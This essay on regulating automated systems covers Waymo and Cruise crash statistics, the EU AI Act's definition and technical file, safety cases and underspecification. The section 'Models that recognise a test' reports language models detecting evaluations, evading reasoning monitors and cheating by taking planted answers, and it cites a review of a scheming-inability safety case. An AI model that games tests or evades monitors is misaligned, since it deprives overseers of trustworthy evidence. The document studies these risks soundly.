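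The United States does not require federal approval of a vehicle's driving behaviour. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found the reports hard to use. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents, many of them trivial. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, but companies still do not have to report their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most of them. *Where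 ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. This method works for every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

### 275 million miles

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) argues that predetermined scenarios are not enough and that someone must also estimate a car's overall crash rate without bias. For deaths, this takes an enormous distance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same zero-failure bound that limits testing of aircraft software. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is lower, it must drive

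ln(20) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost the distance required if there are no deaths, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national figure counts deaths regardless of fault, so one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

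The answer also depends on the benchmark. In the IIHS study, human drivers on city roads other than freeways were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, Waymo would need 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one or 286 million with two. Its actual mileage is between 215 million and 286 million, which is enough with one fatal crash but not with two. The company says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

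### Waymo's crash record

Injuries happen often enough to be used in comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the crashes Waymo cars had in five metropolitan areas with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
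|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −99% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −85% to −77% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes (about 3, 183 and 80), assuming the human benchmark is exact. They account for chance variation in those counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

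The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. A driverless car has less control over these because the driver behind it may fail to stop.

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They read the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

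Some of the detailed results were inconclusive. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but with only three such crashes, the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Waymo's later, more informative figures, it had nine crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 expected.

### The choice of human benchmark

The two studies use very different human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo raises the human count by about half because many injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, a method used in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The IIHS study, by Teoh and colleagues, uses the wider urban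 area and leaves out minor Waymo crashes instead of adding unreported human ones.

Both methods are defensible, and Waymo comes out well ahead under either. But the size of its advantage is less certain than the intervals suggest. Waymo's benchmark also changes as the company moves into different areas and develops its methods. In the edition covering miles up to March 2026, Waymo gave the San Francisco figure as 7.25.

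A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, whereas the new UN rules compare the car with a competent and careful driver. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, sober driver in simulations. It cannot make this comparison using crash rates, because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel.

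Part of Waymo's advantage could come from its cars, which are newer than average. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, tested this with insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were only two percentage points larger against all human-driven cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

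Empty cars may explain more of the reduction in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries did. This is a good reply for the overall result, but empty cars may still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

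### Software that changes during the count

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. Like the bank that refits its default model every month, Waymo has only a short record for the version now in use. It acknowledges that it pools the versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. To decide whether each new version is ready, Waymo relies on its safety case and separate tests.

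Monitoring can catch a large increase in common injuries fairly quickly. Between April and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week. At their average rate, they would have about 10 injury crashes in four weeks, or about 21 if an update to the whole fleet doubled the rate. A regulator that investigated whenever there were 17 or more in four weeks would have an 83% chance of detecting the doubling in that time, and a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate had not changed.

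Serious-injury crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a software update has made Waymo's vehicles more dangerous. If an update doubled their rate, it would add only about one crash every six months, and Waymo might have replaced the software several times before anyone could detect the increase.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). According to an analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian.

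Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach the kind of safe state that German law requires, but here it caused further harm because the car had misidentified what it had hit. Traceability would probably not have revealed the problem, because a reviewer could have traced the manoeuvre to a requirement to clear the road after a minor collision and found that the code met it.

Rushby's idea of specifying the worst tolerable output suggests a better requirement that might have prevented the dragging: after any collision, the car must not move until it has established that nobody is underneath or touching it. Engineers could have arrived at this by asking what would happen if the software misclassified a collision, without foreseeing how the pedestrian would end up there.

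Scenario tests would have helped only if someone had included the aftermath of a crash. A list of common collisions would probably not include a pedestrian whom another car had thrown under the vehicle. But with the better requirement, testers could have placed a dummy against the front of a stationary car and checked whether the car stayed still. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still in similar circumstances.

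Counting serious crashes would probably not have given enough warning. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so the chance that they would already have had such a crash was between about 5% and 39%.

Minor crashes gave engineers more chances to find the fault. The IIHS sample contains 141 Cruise crashes, 91 of them too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Comparing the recordings of such crashes with the software's classification of what had hit the car and where might have revealed misclassifications before one injured anybody.

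Regulators could not have relied on Cruise's own reports, because the first crash reports it sent to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. CTV News reports that the new UN rules require cars to record and store safety-relevant data, so an authority with access to the recordings could check a manufacturer's account against them.

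## The EU AI Act's definition and technical file

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers many industries, and its duties apply only to software that meets its definition of AI. The drafters therefore had to decide whether one definition should cover expert systems, credit scorecards and neural networks. Vehicle regulators hardly have to define AI, because a car needs approval whatever kind of program steers it.

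### From a list of techniques to inference

In its April 2021 proposal, the European Commission defined AI partly by how developers had built it. Software counted as AI if it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions and its developers had used a technique listed in an annex. The annex listed machine learning first, then logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems by name, and finally statistical approaches, search and optimisation. The explicit mention of expert systems is firm evidence that the drafters had them in mind, but they appear as one kind of AI among several, and nothing in the list suggests that the drafters took them as the pattern for the rest.

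Negotiators removed the list from the final Act. Article 3(1) now defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system may adapt after release but need not, so a locked model counts. Recital 12, in the preamble, names two kinds of technique that allow inference, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Statistical approaches are no longer mentioned. The recital also excludes systems that work by "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

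MYCIN seems to fit both the definition, because it drew conclusions from encoded knowledge, and the exclusion, because people wrote all its rules. The non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) put it inside the definition. They describe early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, and their list of logic-based techniques repeats the 2021 annex almost word for word.

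### Systems near the boundary

The guidelines place several other systems on one side or the other.

| System | AI under the guidelines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It reasons from knowledge that experts encoded |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learned from data |
| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules | No | It applies predefined rules without learning |
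| Learned model that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation | No | It only makes an established method faster |
| Forecast that repeats last week's average temperature | No | A basic statistical rule performs as well |
| Database search for last month's customers | No | It carries out explicit instructions |

It is unclear which systems of hand-written rules the definition covers. The digoxin warning, which compares one potassium result with a threshold, is probably outside it, whereas MYCIN is inside because it chained hundreds of rules. The guidelines do not specify how much chaining is enough. They count search methods as AI techniques but exclude the chess program, which works by searching. They also refer in passing to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems they include.

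The definition is even harder to apply to statistical scoring. The European Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", because it considers that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats long use of a method as a sign that the method belongs in this group. The passage is confusing because logistic regression is a statistical model, not an optimisation method. A lender with a traditional scorecard, or the maker of a sepsis alarm like Epic's, could still cite it to argue that the Act does not apply. The argument against the lender is that the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Lenders have relied on logistic regression for decades, so exempting it would remove much of what the legislators presumably meant to cover. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether the exclusion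 applies to these systems.

American bank supervisors now draw almost the opposite line, since their 2026 guidance covers scorecards but not simple hand-written rules. A refused applicant has the same interest in a sound decision under either system.

### A technical file for a credit model

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must write a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain, "as applicable to the relevant AI system". Providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance. No outside body has to read the file before the system is sold, though the authorities can demand it.

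Suppose a company sells lenders a model made of 400 boosted trees. Each tree has seven yes-or-no questions and eight possible outputs, so the fitting procedure sets 2,800 thresholds and 3,200 outputs. The company could complete the main entries as follows. (All the details are invented.)

| Entry in Annex IV | What the provider could truthfully write | Value of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Estimates the chance of default within 12 months on personal loans of up to €20,000 | Real information |
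| General logic | Adds the outputs of 400 trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before | Description of training |
| Key design choices, with reasons and assumptions | Leaves out nationality; higher income never raises the predicted risk; future borrowers should resemble those of 2021 to 2024 | Real information |
| Main classification choices | A loan counts as a default after 90 days without payment | Real information |
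| What the system optimises for | The closest match between predicted and actual defaults, with no weight on equal treatment | Real information |
| Relevance of the parameters | An average ranking of the inputs, by one chosen method | An estimate for the inputs; no truthful answer for the 6,000 fitted numbers |
| Training data | 300,000 loans from four lenders, without the applicants they refused | Real information |
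| Accuracy for particular groups | Predicted and actual defaults by age, region and income | Real information for borrowers; no truthful answer for people the lenders refused |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes | Too many approvals in a recession; employer may act as a proxy for ethnic origin | Real information, but incomplete |
| Planned changes | Retraining every quarter, within stated limits | Real information |

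"General logic" is the phrase that most resembles a demand for an expert system's rules, but the credit company's entry is nearly useless because the same sentence would be true of a model that predicted frost. MYCIN's builders could also have described its general logic as working backwards from a goal, without mentioning an infection. The useful part was the rules, which they could have attached. The credit company could attach its 6,000 numbers, but an inspector could not tell whether any one of them was reasonable.

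Whether the company can state the relevance of its parameters depends on what "parameters" means. Developers normally use the word for the numbers set during training, and the company cannot honestly say how relevant one threshold in tree 217 is. If the drafters meant the inputs, such as income, the company can rank them, although another method might produce a different ranking.

The entry on groups is much more useful, because a lender can act on it without knowing anything about the trees. Suppose the company tests the model on 20,000 later loans. The model predicts 800 defaults and 820 occur, so the total is close. But among the 1,200 borrowers under 25, it predicts 60 defaults and 84 occur. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would usually produce between 45 and 75, so the model probably underestimates the risk for young borrowers.

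Like the bank's back-test, these figures leave out refused applicants, whatever kind of model the lender uses. Lenders could narrow this gap by approving a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse, though this would lead to some additional defaults.

### What lenders and borrowers learn

The technical file is for the authorities, while Article 13 covers what a provider must tell deployers, the organisations that use the system. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations (summarised in the European Commission's *Article 13*).

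A lender can interpret a credit model's output and use it appropriately without tracing the model's reasoning. The lender can interpret a score of 7% if the instructions show that about seven in 100 borrowers with that score default, and can use it appropriately if they also warn that the figure is too low for borrowers under 25. For a credit model, test results can therefore largely replace readable rules.

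Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The law firm Taylor Wessing includes providing these explanations among the deployer's duties. Whatever kind of model it uses, a bank could explain that the model predicted a 9% risk, that the bank refuses applications above 6%, and that the loan officer saw no reason to make an exception.

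Such an explanation still leaves out why the model predicted 9%. It is unclear whether the "main elements of the decision" include the factors behind the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR's right to information about the "logic involved". Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision after seeing a score, a case the GDPR right may not cover.

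### Consistent accuracy and planned changes

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It does not require identical outputs for identical inputs, so a model that samples its answers could comply if its error rate stayed low. But a locked credit model might fail if it kept predicting a 4% default rate after a recession had raised the actual rate to 7%.

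Another part of Article 15 makes sense only for learned models. Developers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. For example, if a credit model wrongly refuses most young applicants, the lender cannot collect evidence that they would have repaid. The next version then learns from data with few young borrowers and may repeat the mistake.

A provider must normally assess a system again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial if the provider had planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical file. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so it should help a company that retrains a locked model every quarter.

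The idea resembles the American change control plans for medical devices, except that a credit company assesses its own plan. It might promise to release a new version only if predicted and actual defaults differ by no more than 10% in every age group. It might instead write that the model "will adapt to new lending data", which would cover almost any future version. The usefulness of Article 43(4) therefore depends on how strictly authorities read these plans once the product is in use.

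### Medical devices, machinery, aircraft and cars

How the Act applies to a product depends on the industry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of this arrangement in July 2026. (It is a separate law from the proposal to amend the GDPR.)

| Use | Which law applies | Who checks | When the high-risk duties apply |
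|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | AI Act | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | AI Act and device law | Usually a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Machinery law, with AI requirements that the Commission must add | As machinery law provides | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and road vehicles | Their own laws | Aviation and vehicle authorities | When the Commission writes the requirements into those laws |

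If the maker of the feeding-tube software sold it in Europe, one body could check it under both device law and the Act in a single assessment. The maker could also combine the quality procedures that the two laws require. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law and similar product laws already protect people at least as well as the Act, so that companies can skip the duplicate requirements.

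For aircraft and vehicles, the Act mostly applies indirectly. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, but an aircraft maker does not have to produce an Annex IV file. This is sensible where the sector's own standards are stricter. A certifier could not tell whether a runway detector was accurate enough for landing from a provider's statement that its accuracy was "appropriate".

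Organisations that assess products must state which technologies they are competent to examine. The European Union gives "symbolic AI and expert systems" a code separate from generative AI and from the five codes for machine learning, which are divided by type of data or learning. This distinction is useful because someone who can check a set of rules for contradictions may not know how to check training images for bias.

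### The product-safety objection

Critics have argued since the first draft that the Act applies product-safety law to something that is not a product. Lilian Edwards wrote in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022) that AI is a system delivered dynamically by many parties, rather than a product or a one-off service. Unlike a kettle, a language model may have several makers, many purposes and a design that changes after release.

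A lender that turns a general chatbot into a credit assessor becomes the provider and must write the technical file. Under the 2026 amendments, the chatbot's developer must supply documentation and disclose known failures, unless it has clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. The lender might then be unable to complete the file's entry on training data, and it could not easily predict how the chatbot would respond to an unusual application.

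Much of the Act, however, makes little sense except for learned systems. Under Article 10, providers must check the quality of the data used for training, validation and testing. If the system was not trained, these duties apply only to the test data. Providers must also monitor the system after release and describe their monitoring plan in the technical file. The 2026 amendments list "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the Act addresses but ordinary product laws may not.

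The legislators also relaxed an unrealistic requirement in the 2021 draft that data sets be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large collection of loan records could meet. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose.

The reply is persuasive for a credit model with one purpose and a known developer, because most entries in its technical file are informative and the others are easy to identify. The objection is stronger for general-purpose systems. The Act has a separate chapter for the models underneath them, but a lender cannot use that chapter to find out how often a chatbot will misjudge loan applicants.

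### Later dates and one harmonised standard

The duties on high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 do not apply yet. They were due to start for most systems on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them a week before that date. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on a decision that standards and other tools were ready, but the Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

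The postponement does not cover Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a loan applicant whom a bank rejects today probably cannot rely on Article 86.

Older systems get a longer exemption. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits a machine with a fixed design but could discourage useful updates to a learned model. A company that released its credit model in November 2027 could sell it unchanged for years, even as borrowers' circumstances became less like those in the training data. If it redesigned the model to restore its accuracy,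 it would have to comply in full. It is unclear whether retraining the same design on new loans would count as a significant change.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into something a company can test. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

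Only one of the standards, EN 18286, has reached the final stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for providers' quality management systems, and it gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It can help a credit company organise its testing, record-keeping and responsibilities, but it does not specify how accurate a credit model must be or how to measure its robustness. The other standards were still in development in October.

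The people who write those standards will decide much of what the Act means in practice. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned about this in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), because the standards bodies had little experience of fundamental rights and providers would mostly assess themselves. A committee could define robustness by a measured error rate in each group of borrowers, or by documents that trace every requirement to a component, which a learned model could satisfy only nominally. Outsiders may struggle to follow that choice. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more open.

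## Evidence that does not depend on reading the rules

A standards committee that stops asking for readable rules has to decide what a developer should show instead. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that screens chest X-rays for lung cancer. Radiologists read only the scans it flags, so a cancer it misses may go untreated for months. Nobody can check the program by reading its weights, and the hospitals still need a reason to trust it. (The program and its figures are invented.)

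### A safety case for the screening program

A safety case is one way to organise such reasons. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build one for a learned component in six stages, each of which adds claims and the evidence for them.

| AMLAS stage | Claim about the screening program | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
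| Scoping | Its main danger to patients is a missed cancer | Hazard analysis of the whole clinic, including who reads which scans |
| Safety requirements | Flagging 90% of cancers, on three listed types of machine, is safe enough | Review by radiologists, and their own results on similar scans |
| Data | The scans represent the patients and machines the program will meet | Counts by machine, age and sex, and a record of who labelled each scan |
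| Learning | The developers had good reasons for their choice of model | Training records and internal tests |
| Verification | The finished model meets the requirement | It flags 558 of 600 cancers in scans kept out of development (93%, with a 95% interval from 90.7% to 94.8%) |
| Deployment | It also works inside the hospitals' computer systems | Trials with real image transfers, including failed ones |

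The top claim is that the program is safe enough to choose which scans radiologists read at these hospitals. This rests on two further claims, that 90% is an acceptable target and that the program meets it. The 600 cancers are good evidence that the program meets the target, but they have no bearing on whether 90% is acceptable. If radiologists who read every scan would find 96% of cancers, the program could meet its target and still leave patients worse off. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people want from a system and what they manage to write down the "semantic gap".

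None of the six stages of AMLAS requires a readable model. Interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if developers can link it to a safety outcome.

A full safety case is much longer than this table. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a pedestrian braking system. It follows the AMLAS process, which produces 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train once on labelled examples. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, finds that it offers little help with language models, where a supplier's update or a cleverly worded request can change the output.

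### Arguments written to persuade

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but it missed the danger of fuel next to hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recalls the findings of the official inquiry, led by Haddon-Cave, a judge. The people who wrote the safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one, and had not involved the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", because they were written to show that a machine was safe, not to find out why it might be dangerous.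 He also warned that the box-and-arrow diagrams engineers use to set out such arguments, as in AMLAS, can dazzle people. But he considered safety cases invaluable when engineers use them properly, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

There is little evidence either way about whether safety cases improve safety. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence base poor and accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. Their admission is more convincing because two of the three helped to write AMLAS. They add that few other safety practices have better evidence.

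A partial remedy is to have someone argue the other side. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a developer's work on its own safety case as motivated reasoning, and compares the remedy to a trial, where the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, developers search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, and record how they dealt with each. For the screening program, one defeater might be that most of the 42 missed cancers lay behind the heart, where the program can detect almost nothing.

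Outside reviewers can find reasons to doubt a safety argument that its developers overlooked. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its 2025 language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. They found no definition of "severe harm" and no statement of whether "the model" included its tools and memory. One step in the argument was that severe harm would require exceptional skill at avoiding detection. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything.

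The review was possible because DeepMind had published its case. Under the AI Act, a badly argued file for a credit model could go unread.

### Equal test scores, different models

The strongest evidence in the screening program's safety case is its test on 600 cancers, but a model that worked differently could have got the same score. Suppose the developers' scans contain two signs of cancer, the density of a shadow (a) and the sharpness of its edge (b). If the two measurements are always equal on the three listed machines, a model that uses a, one that uses b and one that averages them will give identical answers. If a hospital then buys a machine that blurs edges and halves b, the model that uses b loses half its signal, while the one that uses a is unaffected. Nothing in the training data favoured either model, so the random starting weights may have determined which one the hospital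 got.

Researchers call this underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues demonstrated it with real networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2020). They trained models to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The models did about equally well on the standard test, but their results diverged on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. This was a stress test, not a study of clinics, so it is evidence only of what could go wrong in use. It also shows that the right test can tell such models apart.

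The choice of model can matter to patients even if the cameras stay the same. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of each of several medical imaging models, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could not distinguish the accuracy of any versions except two, but the versions often disagreed about individual images. The answer depended on the version for 1.2% of images with one model that classified blood cells, and for 50% with one that read breast ultrasounds.

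A regulator who approves a retrained model because its average score has not fallen may be approving a model that gives many patients different answers. Small improvements are also weak evidence that a new version is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that variation between random seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to say that one medical imaging model is better than another. The new version of Fibresolve, the lung disease software, found three more cases than the old one among 83 patients, and a different seed might have produced a difference of that size.

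Lockfisch and colleagues use the disagreement by running several versions together and sending a patient to a specialist when their answers differ. This catches arbitrary answers but not mistakes that all the versions share. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act requires providers to report how well a high-risk system performs for specific individuals, and that disagreement between equally good models is a suitable measure. This measure would be useful in lending, where an applicant whom 26 of 50 such models would refuse has a good case for review by a loan officer.

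### The argument against approval before release

*When Law Meets Code* (Guedj, 2025) recommends that regulators require stress tests under realistic changes in the data. But such tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no test before release can give regulators the assurance they want about deep learning.

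Stanovsky and colleagues start their argument with crash tests. Because force equals mass times acceleration, engineers have reason to expect that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30 km/h. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a neural network gives the answers it does, so its results on one set of cases do not justify a prediction about the next. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, including three dangerous ones that all happen to contain the word "help". A model could pass by refusing every request with that word, and then assist a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb".

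This is a good objection to short, fixed tests, but it proves less than Stanovsky and colleagues think, because inference from a random sample does not need a causal theory. If the 600 cancers are a random sample of those the program will be given, the interval from 90.7% to 94.8% is valid however the network works. Drug regulators rely on the same reasoning. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, when nobody knew how it worked. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that medicine has partial theories, which scientists can correct after a failure, and that deep learning has none. The lack of a theory makes failures harder to learn from, but it does not invalidate the sample.

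Sampling does fail when future cases differ from past ones, and here their argument is strong. People choose what to type into a chatbot, and someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request until one version works. A random sample of ordinary requests cannot measure how often that person will succeed. By contrast, a camera that inspects vials in a factory photographs the same product under the same lamp every day, so approval before release makes much more sense for it than for the toy.

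Two of their other points are also too broad. They warn that developers will adjust a model until it passes the test, but a regulator can limit this by keeping the test data secret and recording each use, as draft Annex 22 requires. They also note that proving even simple properties of a language model is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The same was true of the networks for avoiding drone collisions, and Reluplex still proved useful properties of them, although language models are vastly larger.

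Stanovsky and colleagues propose that a person approve every output in high-risk uses, however well the model does in tests, and that low-risk products such as games carry warning labels. The approval rule relies on human reviewers, and the doctors in the experiments often accepted wrong advice. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise the danger of a "rubber stamp" but leave the solution to future research. If regulators classed driving as high-risk, the rule would forbid Waymo's taxis, even though their injury crash rate is about 80% below that of human drivers. But nobody had those figures until the taxis were on the road, which supports their view that testing before release can establish only so much.

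### Models that recognise a test

A random sample can also mislead if the model behaves differently during the test. The reasoning that some language models produce before answering now includes statements that a task looks like an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

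OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. It does not consider such reasoning harmful in itself, but warns that models may stop writing it down as training continues. Counting written remarks about being tested could then understate how often a model recognises a test.

In an earlier test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra hard problems and left a second copy of each answer in the testing software, where the model could cheat by taking it. Astra never tried, while another OpenAI model, Sol, usually did. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the trap was easy to recognise and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of the runs. Astra might have behaved well for those reasons. In September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does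 not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly affect test evidence. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1% of real cases but none in tests it recognises, and a regulator requires 300 error-free tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Error rate in the tests | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| Half | 0.5% | 22% |
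| 90% | 0.1% | 74% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

The zero-failure bound, which shows why nobody can test aircraft software for long enough, assumes the conditions in the top row. More tests help in the middle rows but not in the bottom one. A better approach is to remove the clues, for example through shadow deployment in a hospital, and then compare the model's error rates in tests and in use.

Hand-written software can also cheat in tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Engineers had written the instructions for this, and investigators could look for them in the code. A language model that behaves differently in tests may contain no such instructions, and its developers may not have intended the behaviour.

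### Counting 250 cancers

Monitoring avoids this difficulty because it measures real use, but it needs a surprising number of patients. Suppose the hospitals want to know if the screening program's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, has fallen from the required 90% to 85%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of confirmed cancers they need is

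n = [1.645√(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842√(0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 250

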